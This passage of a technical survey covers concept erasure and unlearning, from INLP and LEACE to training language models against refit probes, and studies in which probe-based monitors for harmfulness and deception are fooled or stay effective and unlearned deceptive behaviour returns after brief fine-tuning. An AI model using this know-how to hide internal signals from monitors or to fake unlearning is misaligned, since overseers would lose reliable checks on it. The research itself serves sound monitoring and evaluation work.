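Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, instead treat erasure as a contest between a linear predictor $\theta$ and a projection $P$ that may remove at most $k$ directions:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{P \in \mathcal{P}_k}\ \sum_n \ell\big(s_n,\ \theta^\top P h_n\big).$$

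The optimization adjusts the predictor to lower its loss $\ell$ and the projection to raise that loss. Training a model against a probe that the researcher keeps refitting is similar, except that training can change the model in many more ways than deleting $k$ directions.

When $\ell$ is the squared error, the best single direction to remove is the covariance between the vectors and the label. In the two-coordinate example this is $(1,0)$, since only the first coordinate covaries with $s$. Removing it leaves $(0, m)$, which keeps $m$ but contains no information about the town. INLP first removes the direction that best predicts the label, which is generally a different one. Ravfogel and colleagues use this difference to prove that INLP can remove more directions than necessary.

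They found no such formula for logistic regression. The search is also difficult because the average of two projection matrices is usually not a projection matrix, so the permitted set isn't convex. Their method, R-LACE, instead searches the smallest convex set that contains the projections. It takes a gradient step for the predictor and another for the matrix, moves the matrix back into the set, and repeats.

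*Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) reports that projecting out one direction, the difference between the two class means, hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP.

### Equal means and linear guardedness

A theorem in *LEACE* explains why a single projection can be enough. Let $R$ be the hidden state, $S$ the label, and $S_j$ an indicator that equals 1 when the label is $j$ and 0 otherwise. If every label has positive probability $p_j$ and $R$ has a finite mean, then

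$$R \text{ linearly guards } S \iff \mathbb{E}[R \mid S = j] = \mathbb{E}[R] \text{ for every } j \iff \mathrm{Cov}(R_i, S_j) = 0 \text{ for every } i, j.$$

Linear guardedness means that, for any convex loss, no linear predictor $b + AR$ achieves a lower expected loss than the best constant guess. The theorem doesn't assume that the hidden states follow a Gaussian or any other particular distribution.

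To prove guardedness from equal means, take any linear predictor and any convex loss $L$. Jensen's inequality states that the average of a convex function is at least the function of the average. Applying it within each class gives

$$\mathbb{E}\big[L(b + AR,\ S)\big] \ \ge\ \mathbb{E}\big[L(b + A\,\mathbb{E}[R \mid S],\ S)\big] \ =\ \mathbb{E}\big[L(b + A\,\mathbb{E}[R],\ S)\big].$$

The equality holds because we assume all class means are the same. The right-hand side is the loss of a predictor that gives the same output for every hidden state, so no linear predictor can have a lower loss than the best constant predictor.

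For the other direction, suppose that a constant guess is optimal for cross-entropy. The best constant predicts each label with its overall frequency $p_j$. At an optimum, the derivative of the expected loss with respect to the weights for label $j$ must be zero:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(p_j - S_j)\,R\big] = p_j\big(\mathbb{E}[R] - \mathbb{E}[R \mid S = j]\big) = 0.$$

Since each $p_j$ is positive, a small change in the probe's weights would lower the loss if any class mean differed from the overall mean. Each class mean therefore equals the overall mean, which is equivalent to zero covariance because $\mathrm{Cov}(R_i, S_j) = p_j\,(\mathbb{E}[R_i \mid S=j] - \mathbb{E}[R_i])$.

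Even if training against refit linear probes succeeds completely, it therefore guarantees only that the class means coincide. The classes can still differ in their spread, their shape, and the correlations between their coordinates, as in the four-point code from the previous section.

### The closed-form eraser

An affine edit $r(h) = Ph + b$ produces linearly guarded vectors exactly when $P$ maps every column of the covariance matrix $\Sigma_{RS}$ to zero. Many edits satisfy this, including one that sets every vector to zero, so *LEACE* derives the one that changes the vectors least in mean squared distance:

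$$r(h) = h - \Sigma_{RR}^{1/2}\ \Pi\ \Sigma_{RR}^{-1/2}\,\big(h - \mathbb{E}[R]\big).$$

$\Sigma_{RR}$ is the covariance matrix of the hidden states. If it is singular, a pseudoinverse replaces the inverse. The formula first centres the vector and whitens it, so that all directions have equal variance and are uncorrelated. The matrix $\Pi$ then keeps only the directions that covary with the label. Finally, the formula undoes the whitening and subtracts the result from the original vector.

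In the two-coordinate example, the eraser computes $s$ by subtracting the second coordinate from the first, then subtracts $s$ from the first coordinate, which leaves $(m, m)$. The mean squared change is 1. For the projection that leaves $(0, m)$, it is 5, because the projection also deletes the $m$ in the first coordinate.

The closed-form eraser removes at most $k-1$ dimensions to erase a label with $k$ values, so it removed 17 when erasing 18 parts of speech from the language model BERT. INLP removed 360 dimensions in 20 rounds, and a linear classifier could still predict part of speech better than by always guessing the most common one. In a separate test on gender, only the closed-form eraser reduced logistic regression to chance with a small edit. R-LACE came close but was about 100 times slower.

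*Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) distinguishes predictive erasure, such as INLP and R-LACE, from covariance-based erasure, such as LEACE. Covariance-based erasure never trains a probe, so it can't overfit to a particular probe's weights. But it estimates means and covariances from a sample, so after erasure the class means match exactly on that sample but only approximately on new data.

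### Erasing against nonlinear probes

INLP's loop also works with nonlinear classifiers. *Shielded Representations* (2023) trains a neural network to predict the label, approximates the network near each vector with a linear function, and projects the vector to where that function gives a probability of one half. This reduces to INLP's projection when the classifier is linear, but with a neural network each vector moves in its own direction, so the edit needn't remove any dimension from the whole collection.

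Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues (2022) extended the R-LACE game to kernels in *Kernelized Concept Erasure*. A kernel $\kappa(x, y)$ measures the similarity of two vectors as the dot product $\phi(x)\cdot\phi(y)$ of two longer feature vectors. For example, a quadratic kernel's features include products of pairs of coordinates, so a linear predictor on them can draw a curved boundary in the original space. The researchers played the game on a 1,024-dimensional approximation of the kernel features, to keep the computation manageable, and removed a single direction.

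The game produces edited features, but later layers or classifiers need ordinary vectors. So they trained a neural network with two hidden layers to turn each original word vector into a new one whose features resemble the edited ones, then tried to recover gender from the new vectors.

This experiment used the same GloVe gender labels as the INLP experiment, and every kernel classifier scored above 99% before erasure. The table shows average accuracy after erasure, where chance is about 49%. The matching adversary uses the same kernel and settings as the eraser. The adversaries in the other columns use fixed settings that differ from the eraser's even when the kernel type is the same.

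| Kernel used for erasure | Matching adversary | Polynomial | Gaussian | Laplace | Linear | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polynomial | 59% | 98% | 96% | 93% | 55% | 97% |
| Gaussian | 69% | 98% | 96% | 93% | 59% | 97% |
| Laplace | 75% | 98% | 96% | 94% | 61% | 97% |
| Linear | 54% | 98% | 96% | 93% | 54% | 97% |
| Sigmoid | 49% | 98% | 93% | 89% | 65% | 97% |
| Equal mixture of all five | 49% | 98% | 96% | 94% | 58% | 97% |

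Most erasers substantially weakened the matching adversary, though the averages for the polynomial, Gaussian and Laplace kernels varied by 11 to 16 points between runs. The erasers were no use against the neural network. Changing only the polynomial kernel's settings raised the adversary's accuracy from 59% to 98%. The nonlinear erasers generally did no better than the linear one against adversaries from outside the eraser's family.

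Ravfogel and colleagues explain that changing the kernel or its settings changes the features, so a label made unreadable in one set of features may still be readable in another. They add that even the features of a linear kernel are not a proper subset of those of a quadratic kernel. Their main explanation doesn't rely on this claim, which depends on the kernel's constant term, since the features of $(\gamma\,x \cdot y + \alpha)^2$ do include a rescaled copy of each coordinate when $\alpha > 0$.

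A small example supports their explanation. Let $a$ and $b$ be independent random signs, and store the triple $(a,\ b,\ s a b)$. Every coordinate, and every product of two coordinates, has the same mean for Tromsø as for Bergen. By the theorem above, no quadratic probe can achieve a lower convex loss than a constant guess, but a cubic probe can recover $s$ by multiplying all three coordinates. Adding more random signs in the same way would defeat probes of any fixed degree.

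### From equal means to independence

Erasure protects a label from every decoder only if it leaves the hidden states statistically independent of the label, meaning they have the same distribution in every class. Any function of the hidden states then also has the same distribution in every class, so no decoder can tell the classes apart.

The Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which Gretton and colleagues proposed in 2005, turns independence into a quantity that a computer can minimise. It extends the condition for linear guardedness. The sum of all the squared covariances $\mathrm{Cov}(R_i, S_j)^2$ is zero exactly when $R$ linearly guards $S$. HSIC computes the same sum for the kernel features of the hidden state and of the label. With $n$ examples, a standard estimate is

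$$\widehat{\mathrm{HSIC}} = \frac{1}{n^2}\,\mathrm{tr}(K C L C),$$

where $K$ holds the kernel similarities between all pairs of hidden states, $L$ holds those between all pairs of labels, and $C = I - \tfrac1n \mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top$ subtracts the averages. The kernel makes it unnecessary to write out the features, which can be infinite in number.

Whether zero HSIC implies independence depends on the kernel. A kernel is *characteristic* if two distributions with the same average features must be the same distribution. The Gaussian kernel is characteristic, but the linear kernel isn't, because different distributions can share a mean. On the four-point code, HSIC is 0 with a linear kernel and about 0.10 with the Gaussian kernel $\exp(-d^2/4)$, where $d$ is the distance between two points.

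In *Kernelized Concept Erasure*, a Gaussian eraser failed against a neural network. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) argue in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* that such methods perform only a linear erasure in the feature space, and so protect only against linear predictors there. For broader protection, HSIC has to be zero for the vectors the eraser outputs. The neural network scored 97% on the new word vectors, so they were far from meeting that condition.

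Even with a characteristic kernel, the guarantee holds only when HSIC is exactly zero. Suppose one coordinate of the hidden state is spread evenly over a long interval, and the answer alternates between Tromsø and Bergen every hundredth of a unit. A Gaussian kernel with a width of 1 averages over many of these alternations, so HSIC is almost zero, but a decoder with fine enough resolution can recover every answer. A small HSIC is therefore strong evidence that smooth decoders can't recover the answer, but weaker evidence that other decoders can't.

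### Obliviator and the cost of erasure

Akbari and colleagues built a method, Obliviator, that reduces HSIC in repeated rounds. Each round has two steps. The first trains a small neural network, the encoder, to turn its input vectors $R_i$ into new vectors $R'$ that minimise

$$\mathrm{HSIC}(R', S) \;-\; \tau_0\,\mathrm{HSIC}(R', R_0) \;-\; \tau_i\,\mathrm{HSIC}(R', R_i) \;-\; \tau_y\,\mathrm{HSIC}(R', Y),$$

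where $R_0$ is the original hidden state, $Y$ is a task label worth preserving, and the $\tau$ weights set how much each term counts. The first term removes the unwanted label, and the others stop the encoder from discarding everything else. Without task labels, the method drops the last term.

The second step searches for functions of $R'$ that covary strongly with the information to be preserved and not at all with the unwanted label. The values of these functions become the next round's input.

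The researchers tested Obliviator on three datasets. Bias in Bios contains biographies, with profession as the task and gender as the unwanted label. Dial-Sentiment and Dial-Mention contain tweets whose dialect, African-American or Standard American English, is used as the label for race. The vectors came from models including BERT, GPT-2, a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and a small Llama 3.2 model. For every result, they trained ten adversaries (seven Gaussian-kernel classifiers with different settings and three neural networks) and reported the accuracy of the best one.

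Obliviator reduced the best adversary's accuracy to about that of always guessing the most common label on all three datasets. With BERT fine-tuned for the task and task labels available, the best earlier method left the adversary 12 points above that level on Dial-Mention, 13 on Dial-Sentiment and 14 on Bias in Bios. With frozen BERT and no task labels, the gaps were 12, 9 and 8 points.

How much task accuracy this costs depends on the model and on how closely the task is tied to the unwanted label. Part-way through erasure on fine-tuned BERT, gender accuracy was about 60% and profession accuracy still around 85%. With the DeepSeek model and task labels, full erasure cost only a little profession accuracy. In a more controlled test, the researchers varied the share of African-American English among happy tweets and gave sad tweets the opposite share. They used vectors from DeepMoji, a network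 trained to predict emojis, and no task labels. The table gives sentiment accuracy as race accuracy falls:

| Race accuracy of the best adversary | 50% share | 60% share | 70% share | 80% share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before erasure | 75.4% | 75.6% | 74.2% | 72.4% |
| 75% | 75.3% | 74.7% | 73.9% | 70.4% |
| 65% | 74.8% | 72.9% | 68.8% | 64.1% |
| 55% | 74.5% | 69.6% | 62.8% | 57.8% |

Erasure lowers sentiment accuracy by less than one point when race and sentiment are unrelated, but by almost 15 points when they are strongly related. Akbari and colleagues attribute the difference to biased sampling, which distorts the estimate of HSIC. Some loss would be unavoidable even with a perfect estimate. In a balanced population with the 80% share, a classifier whose input is independent of race must predict "happy" equally often for both groups, so it will be wrong on at least 30% of tweets. Unlearning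 may involve a similar trade-off when the knowledge to be removed is closely related to knowledge in the retain set.

Erasure also slowed as accuracy approached chance. On frozen BERT without task labels, Obliviator needed about 22 seconds to bring gender accuracy from 99.4% to 70%, and 324 seconds to bring it from 60% to chance. Training a single encoder on the same loss, without repeated rounds or the second step, lowered adversary accuracy at first, but it then levelled off above chance. This suggests that adding HSIC to an unlearning loss and running gradient descent once may not bring adversaries down to chance, though the experiment used encoders with only one or four hidden layers.

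Obliviator's results are much stronger than those of the kernel game, but they still come from tests against particular adversaries. Akbari and colleagues describe a theoretical guarantee for optimal nonlinear erasure as an open problem, and they found that some neural adversaries scored at chance only because their training had failed. *LEACE* conjectures that protecting a label from nonlinear adversaries in general is infeasible without destroying other information, unless one knows in detail how the data were generated. In the worst case, the vectors could encode the label cryptographically.

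### From a label to a fact

These results apply to unlearning only with several qualifications. The first is that guardedness is a property of a whole data distribution. Ravfogel and colleagues warned when they introduced INLP that a dataset of many professions could be guarded for gender while a classifier could still recover gender among the nurses. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* also distinguishes global guardedness from guardedness within each task group. For Daria Holm, suppose the representations for Tromsø lie on one side of those for Bergen when the prompt is a question and on the other side when it is an unfinished sentence. The differences between the means can cancel over all the prompts, although a linear probe trained only on questions recovers the birthplace perfectly.

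An experiment in *LEACE* fits this warning. Erasing gender from BERT's vectors for biographies reduced the typical gap between men and women in how often a classifier recognised their profession from 0.198 to 0.084. Refitting the classifier on the erased vectors raised the gap to 0.158. Global guardedness doesn't cover this gap, because the gap is measured within each profession.

The guarantee also covers only the layer that was edited. A later layer can turn nonlinear traces of the label into linear ones, so *LEACE* proposes "concept scrubbing", which applies an eraser at every layer from first to last, fitting each one on the states produced by the earlier edits. Scrubbing parts of speech from the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model raised its prediction loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while removing the same number of random directions had no measurable effect. Part of speech is a very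 broad concept, and the researchers called for tests on much narrower ones.

Erasing a fact also differs from erasing a label, because an eraser needs a label that varies. Holm has only one birthplace, so questions about her alone provide no class means to compare. A researcher could label questions about many authors by birthplace, but erasing that label would also hide the birthplaces of authors in the retain set. Forget sets are also small. TOFU's largest has 400 questions, far fewer than a typical hidden state has dimensions, so class means that match on those questions may not match on new ones.

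Erasure also does not change what the model has stored. An eraser is an extra operation on the hidden states, and anyone with access to the model can remove it. An engineer could merge it into the next layer's weights, but the value vectors in earlier layers that push the output towards Tromsø would stay the same, and a probe placed before the eraser would still give the same results.

Full independence is too strict a standard for removal, just as zero mutual information was, because even the retain-only reference model would have an HSIC above zero.

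Finally, the vectors in these experiments don't change in response to the eraser, but during unlearning, the weights that produce the hidden states keep changing to lower the loss. *LEACE* suggests building concept scrubbing into training, but leaves open whether gradient descent would get around it by encoding the label "in completely nonlinear ways".

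## Does refitting the probe during training prevent the problem?

Refitting the probe during training prevents the simplest failure, in which the hidden states change and a fixed probe no longer detects the information in them. But the probe's training score is still unreliable. In the original experiment, a probe that kept learning throughout training ended at chance accuracy, and a new probe of the same design then recovered information that the first had missed.

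### The min-max objective

With a refit probe, training becomes a game between two sets of weights:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \Big[L_{\text{forget}}(\theta) + \alpha\,L_{\text{retain}}(\theta) + \beta\,\max_{\phi \in \mathcal V} A(\theta,\phi)\Big].$$

The symbols are the same as before, and $A$ could be the probe's negative cross-entropy. The inner maximisation looks for the best probe for the current model, and the outer minimisation changes the model so that even the best probe does badly.

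Solving the inner problem exactly after every model update would be slow. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* compares three ways of handling it:

| Regime | What the researcher does with the probe after each model update |
|---|---|
| Frozen | Nothing |
| Continuously updated | Trains it for a fixed number of further steps, starting from its current weights |
| Retrained | Discards its weights and fits a new probe from scratch |

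A one-dimensional example shows how much the choice can matter. Suppose the hidden state is $h = s\,m + n$, where $s$ is $+1$ for Tromsø and $-1$ for Bergen, $n$ is Gaussian noise with variance 1, and training can change $m$. The probe has a single weight $w$ and answers Tromsø when $wh$ is positive. Let its objective be

$$A = w\,m - \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\,w^2,$$

which rewards agreement with the label and penalises large weights. The model lowers $A$ by moving $m$ in the direction of $-w$.

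If $w$ is frozen at a positive value, $m$ falls at a steady rate, passes zero and keeps falling. At $m = -1$, the frozen probe is right only 16% of the time, but a refit probe is right 84% of the time, the same as at $m = +1$. If the researcher instead refits the probe to its optimum after every small model step, then $w = m/\lambda$ and the push on $m$ is proportional to $m$. So $m$ shrinks towards zero and the linear signal disappears.

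A probe that learns at the same pace as the model can end up with neither result. Take $\lambda = 0$, and let both sides follow their gradients:

$$\frac{dm}{dt} = -w, \qquad \frac{dw}{dt} = m.$$

Starting from $m = 1$ and $w = 0$, the solution is $m = \cos t$ and $w = \sin t$, which circles forever. The probe is better than chance for half of each cycle and worse for the other half, so its average accuracy is exactly 50%. A probe refit at a random moment would be right about 73% of the time. With a positive $\lambda$ the oscillation dies away, and giving the probe many steps for each model step brings it close to the fully refit case. We can't tell from a training curve that hovers around chance which of these is happening.

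### An adversary at chance

Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, tested this kind of training on tweets. They wanted classifiers that ignore a protected attribute of the tweet's writer (race, gender or age). An LSTM, a network that reads text one word at a time, turned each tweet into a vector. Two small networks, each with one hidden layer, took this vector as input. One performed the main task, and the other, the adversary, predicted the protected attribute.

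They trained all the components together using gradient reversal. A layer between the LSTM and the adversary passes the LSTM's vector forward unchanged, but multiplies the adversary's gradient by $-\beta$ during the backward pass. The same backward pass therefore trains the adversary to predict the attribute and the LSTM to prevent that prediction.

The two main tasks were to predict whether a tweet had contained positive or negative emojis (sentiment) and whether it had mentioned another user (mention). The researchers first deleted the emojis and user names from the text. Race labels came from a corpus with dialect labels inferred from location and wording. Gender and age labels came from a second corpus, of 436 annotated Twitter users. Each corpus supplied at least 160,000 training tweets and 10,000 for evaluation, balanced so that guessing would be right half the time.

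On the sentiment task, the adversary's accuracy for race fell to around 50% and stayed there for the rest of training. After 50 passes through the data it stood at 49.0%. Elazar and Goldberg then fixed the LSTM's weights and trained a fresh classifier, the attacker, on its vectors. The attacker had the same architecture as the adversary and used the same tweets, but it reached 56.0%. The other combinations showed the same pattern:

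| Main task and attribute | Attacker, no adversary in training | Attacker, after adversarial training | Attacker's lead over the adversary (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, race | 64.5% | 56.0% | 5.0 |
| Mention, race | 71.5% | 63.1% | 9.2 |
| Mention, gender | 60.1% | 58.5% | 8.0 |
| Mention, age | 59.4% | 57.3% | 6.9 |

(The first lead is 5.0 points rather than 7.0, apparently because a classifier that is right 49% of the time is as informative as one that is right 51% of the time. Anyone can reverse its answers.)

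Adversarial training removed some of the information about race and gender. The attacker's margin over chance fell by 59% for race on the sentiment task but by only 16% for gender, a difference that did not show in the adversary's own score. Accuracy on the main tasks fell by at most 2.7 points.

Elazar and Goldberg tested whether the LSTM had overfit, hiding the attribute only in the tweets it had trained on. They trained attackers on 90% of those tweets and tested them on the remaining 10%. The attackers scored between 58.1% and 64.3%, so the attribute was readable even in tweets the LSTM had trained on. On 166,000 tweets not used in the adversarial training, the accuracy of predicting race from the sentiment model rose from 56.0% to 59.7%.

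### Why the inner player can lose

The probe in training can fail for two quite different reasons, which a pair of inequalities separates. If $\phi_t$ is the probe at step $t$, then

$$A(\theta, \phi_t)\ \le\ \max_{\phi \in \mathcal V} A(\theta,\phi)\ \le\ \max_{\text{all decoders}} A.$$

The first gap occurs when the current probe isn't the best in its family, and the second when the family is too weak. Elazar and Goldberg's attacker had the same architecture as the adversary, so the first gap explains why it did better. Any information that only another kind of decoder could read would be in addition to what the attacker recovered.

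Lag is one cause, because the adversary is always fitting vectors that the LSTM has just changed, as in the circling example. Elazar and Goldberg tried letting the adversary train for several epochs before its gradient reached the LSTM, and separately tried resetting the adversary's weights every few epochs. Neither did better than their other methods. It therefore seems unlikely that lag was the whole problem, although training the adversary first doesn't prevent lag later, and they give no figures for these attempts.

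The adversary may also have had too little capacity. They widened its hidden layer from 300 units to as many as 8,000 and left the attacker's at 300. For gender, the widest adversary reduced the attacker's accuracy from 58.5% to 55.4%. For race on the sentiment task, no wider adversary did better than the original. They also built a version of the sentiment data in which 80% of one sentiment class came from one racial group and 80% of the other class came from the other group. On that data, the attacker's accuracy was 60.6% when the encoder was trained against the 300-unit adversary, and between 63.8% and 69.4% when it was trained against wider ones. The extra capacity may have helped so little because training didn't find good weights for the wider adversaries.

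The remaining problem is incomplete optimisation, which affects both the probe and the model. A linear probe pushes the hidden states along its weight vector, so a probe stuck near a constant guess, with small weights, barely changes the model. The same is true of a nonlinear adversary whose output hardly depends on the hidden state. A probe that performs at chance may therefore have stopped training the model to remove the information, as well as stopped detecting it.

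The LSTM's training may also have been incomplete. Elazar and Goldberg repeated the race experiment ten times and looked for tweets that at least nine of the ten attackers classified the same way. Words that occurred only in those tweets were significantly rarer in the training data than words that occurred only in tweets on which the attackers split evenly. They attribute this to the vectors for rare words receiving too few updates to lose their association with one group. This can account for only part of the leak, because most of it came from the recurrent part of the network. The attacker scored 59.3% when they joined the word vectors of an unprotected model to the recurrent part of a protected one, and 67.8% when they joined protected word vectors to an unprotected recurrent part.

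Increasing the adversary's weight did not solve the problem either. Tripling it raised the attacker's accuracy on race from 56.0% to 60.2%, and at five times the weight the sentiment classifier never exceeded 50% accuracy. For age, a weight of five gave the best result, an attacker accuracy of 53.2%, but lowered the main-task score by 5.7 points. In some settings, several adversaries initialized differently worked better than one. With five, the attacker's accuracy on race fell to 54.8%, but with two it was 57.4%, and with ten the model failed to learn the main task. No configuration worked best in every setting, and none stopped the leakage completely.

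These were small recurrent networks trained on short texts, and the leaks were modest. The result still matters for unlearning because the attacker's only advantage over the adversary was that it trained on vectors that stayed fixed.

### Updated probes in language models

Fine-tuning a language model gives the researcher more room, since the probe is tiny compared with the model and many probe steps per model step cost little. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* uses this to train models to be less harmful or more honest. At each step the model writes its own answers, and the loss is

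$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal T|}\sum_{t \in \mathcal T}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\max\big(0,\ 1 + z_k(h_t)\big)\ +\ \kappa\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\text{base}}\,\|\,p_\theta\big).$$

Here $\mathcal T$ is the set of tokens in those answers, and $z_k$ is the score of probe $k$, which is positive when the probe detects the unwanted property. The first term is the hinge loss from the earlier single-probe example, summed over $K$ probes. The second term, the KL anchor, has weight $\kappa$ and penalises the model for departing from the original model's word probabilities in ordinary, harmless exchanges.

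The researchers fitted the harmfulness probes at layer 19, using 750 harmful and 750 harmless answers from an existing dataset. In the updated regime, they trained a single linear probe for 2,000 more steps after every model update. They also tried sets of 16 probes on nonlinear features. Fine-tuning took only 50 model steps.

With frozen probes, the probe loss went to zero while the harmfulness score on 100 test prompts stayed above 0.40 for every model and probe type. That score, StrongREJECT, runs from 0 to 1 and uses a judge to rate how much usable help an answer gives to a harmful request. On 40 separate requests, the selected models scored as follows:

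| Model and probe regime | One linear probe | 16 nonlinear probes |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, before training | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Frozen | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| Continuously updated | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| Retrained from scratch | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| Llama 3 8B with refusals removed, before training | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Frozen | 0.53 | 0.63 |
| Continuously updated | 0.22 | 0.05 |
| Retrained from scratch | 0.10 | 0.22 |

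Updating the probes made a large difference, but retraining them from scratch had no consistent advantage over continuing from their current weights. During training, the refit linear probes turned by up to about 90 degrees from their starting direction, so the original weights could be almost useless by the end. Qwen3-14B's honesty score also rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with single linear probes, and to 0.75 with sets of them, on a benchmark that tests whether a model contradicts its own stated beliefs under pressure.

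These changes are real, but some are worse than the scores suggest. The harmlessness models rarely refused outright. One answered a request for a bomb tutorial with a recipe for chicken fajitas, and a large share of their answers, particularly Mistral's, were broken text. The honesty model's answers stayed coherent.

The harmful behaviour also came back easily. The researchers fine-tuned four of the Llama models on 400 harmless conversations. One model trained against the nonlinear probes went from 0.09 to 0.83, and one trained against a linear probe went from 0.08 to 0.91. The ordinary Llama 3 8B Instruct stayed at about 0.12 after the same fine-tuning. The researchers had trained the new behaviour as a small adjustment on top of a model with its refusals removed, and they suggest, but did not test, that further fine-tuning may override that adjustment. An unlearned model that behaved like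 this would fail a relearning test.

### What fresh probes can still read

After training against the updated probes, the researchers fitted new linear probes from scratch. At the best layer, these reached an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.90 for harmfulness and 0.98 to 0.99 for dishonesty. The original models had given 0.88 and 0.89 for harmfulness and 0.99 for dishonesty, so the training had barely affected how well a new linear probe could detect either property. Linear probes could still detect the property even after training against nonlinear ones. Changes were similarly small on most other datasets. The largest drop was from 0.97 to 0.91, for Mistral on the kind of prompts used in fine-tuning.

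The loss probably explains much of this. Each refit probe learns to separate the dataset's harmful answers from its harmless ones. The model can lower the loss by writing answers that fall on the harmless side, without making the two groups in the dataset harder to tell apart. When a fresh probe was fitted to one trained model, its highest scores in a harmless recipe were on the word "bomb", so it was still responding to the topic after the behaviour had changed.

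Wehner and Fritz (2025) compared old and new probes more directly in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*. They trained Gemma-3-1B, a small model without alignment training, to respond to toxic online comments. They trained each linear probe on 500 of the model's responses, which a separate text classifier had labelled as toxic or not.

They used the probes in two ways. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on toxic comments, they added a frozen probe's toxicity estimate to the loss as a penalty. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to prefer one of two responses, they used the probe only to select the pairs. The model wrote five responses to each prompt, and they paired the ones the probe rated least and most toxic. No gradient passed through the probe in DPO, so the coupling was indirect.

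To see whether detection survived, Wehner and Fritz measured the AUROC of the probes used in training, of two held-out probes fitted to the original model, and of two new probes fitted to the trained model:

| Training | Toxic responses | Training probes | Held-out probes | Retrained probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, text classifier chooses pairs | 11% | n/a | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| DPO, one probe | 14% | 0.977 | 0.938 | 0.926 |
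| DPO, ten probes | 15% | 0.987 | 0.994 | 0.992 |
| SFT, no probe penalty | 38% | 0.974 | 0.957 | 0.958 |
| SFT, one frozen probe | 35% | 0.942 | 0.947 | 0.973 |
| SFT, ten frozen probes | 35% | 0.958 | 0.943 | 0.957 |

The original model gave toxic responses 22% or 23% of the time, so the probe penalty only slightly reduced the harm done by fine-tuning on toxic text. With 100 test prompts, the difference between 38% and 35% is three responses.

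In SFT, the single frozen probe lost a little accuracy, and a retrained probe recovered it. Using ten probes that took turns in the loss was no better than using one. Their weight vectors had an average cosine similarity of only 0.25, so they were fairly different classifiers for the same task. If many directions separate the same two classes, training against a few of them can leave the others working, much as INLP had to remove one direction after another.

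The frozen probe's AUROC of 0.942 may also be misleading, because AUROC doesn't change if training lowers all the scores equally, which Wehner and Fritz think is roughly what happened. A probe with a high AUROC may therefore have stopped flagging anything at its old threshold, which would look like successful unlearning in an audit.

The DPO rows are harder to interpret. Detection fell most when no probe was involved, and Wehner and Fritz suggest that choosing pairs by probe score encourages the model to keep the features the probe uses. But they ran each experiment once and describe the results as noisy. The model trained with the text classifier also produced the fewest toxic responses, which left fewer positive examples for fitting and testing a new probe. That could account for some of the drop to 0.770.

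A probe direction fitted before training can become misleading even if the training loss doesn't include a probe. *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets* (Tang and Khanna, 2026) studied two 32-billion-parameter reasoning models that answer a question correctly in a neutral setting but endorse a user's false answer when the system prompt tells them to please the user. One method, counterfactual distillation, trains the model to give the same answer under that prompt as it gives in the neutral setting. It reduced deceptive answers on held-out questions from 66.6% to 0.7% for QwQ-32B, and from 50.4% to 2.5% for a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1.

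They then compared hidden states at the end of the prompt, with and without the pressure. The difference between the two averages in the original model defines a direction. At layer 56, the average position of the pressured prompts along that direction went from $+176$ to $-171$ in QwQ, and from $+210$ to $-126$ in the other model. A logistic probe refitted to the changed states still separated the two settings with 0.93 to 0.99 accuracy across the layers tested, compared with 0.99 before. Someone who measured only the original direction could easily think the model no longer represented the pressure.

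The refit probe's success isn't evidence that deception survived, because the probe separated pressured prompts from neutral ones, not lies from honest answers. The two kinds of prompt contain different words, so even a model that had never deceived anyone would probably have distinguishable hidden states for them. Tang and Khanna tried to predict from the original model's hidden states which questions it would answer deceptively, but that probe was barely better than chance, so they couldn't test whether unlearning had removed the signal.

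The sign flip is more informative alongside Tang and Khanna's relearning test. Ten fine-tuning steps on deceptive examples raised the rate at which QwQ's answers endorsed the false claim from 1.1% to 65.2%, and the other model's from 4.9% to 82.5%. The same ten examples produced the behaviour on only 44% and 31% of the questions where the original models had resisted. Tang and Khanna suggest that distillation added a late shift that cancels the response to pressure, and that a few fine-tuning steps undo it. The probe results are consistent with that explanation but don't establish it.

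The results also show that a model can carry information it no longer acts on. After counterfactual distillation, QwQ followed 74.8% of harmless system-prompt instructions, down from 94.2%, and kept 2 of the 30 secrets its prompts asked it to keep, down from 27. The model often behaved as though the system prompt wasn't there, but a linear probe could still detect the prompt almost perfectly.

### Opposite requirements for alignment and unlearning

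When the goal is to make a model harmless, it is good that fresh probes still work. The model may need to recognise a harmful request in order to avoid helping with it, and an independent auditor can check the model afterwards if the concept stays readable. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* presents its results as evidence that training on a model's internals need not spoil later monitoring, though detectability can be lost in other settings.

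For someone trying to remove Daria Holm's birthplace, the same result would mean failure. If a fresh linear probe can identify Tromsø for authors outside its training data about as well as it could before unlearning, the knowledge is still there in an easily usable form, even if the training probe scores low. The alignment researchers want AUROC to stay close to the original model's, whereas unlearning succeeds only if it falls to the retain-only reference model's.

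Refitting might fail less badly in unlearning than it did with the alignment loss. Changing what the model writes was enough to satisfy the alignment loss, even if the two classes remained distinguishable. An unlearning loss with the min-max term is much harder to satisfy, because the probe has to fail on the forget-set questions themselves. Methods such as PARS, which trains against probes during unlearning, try to meet this requirement. Elazar and Goldberg's objective is closer to the unlearning loss, and it did reduce the readable information, though only a separately trained attacker could measure by how much.

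Even if the probe were refitted optimally at every step, training would guard only against probes from the same family, as the erasure theorem showed for linear probes. After training, researchers should still fit a new probe from that family to check the optimisation, then try decoders from families that the loss never included.

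## Do other decoders find what linear probes miss after activation-based unlearning?

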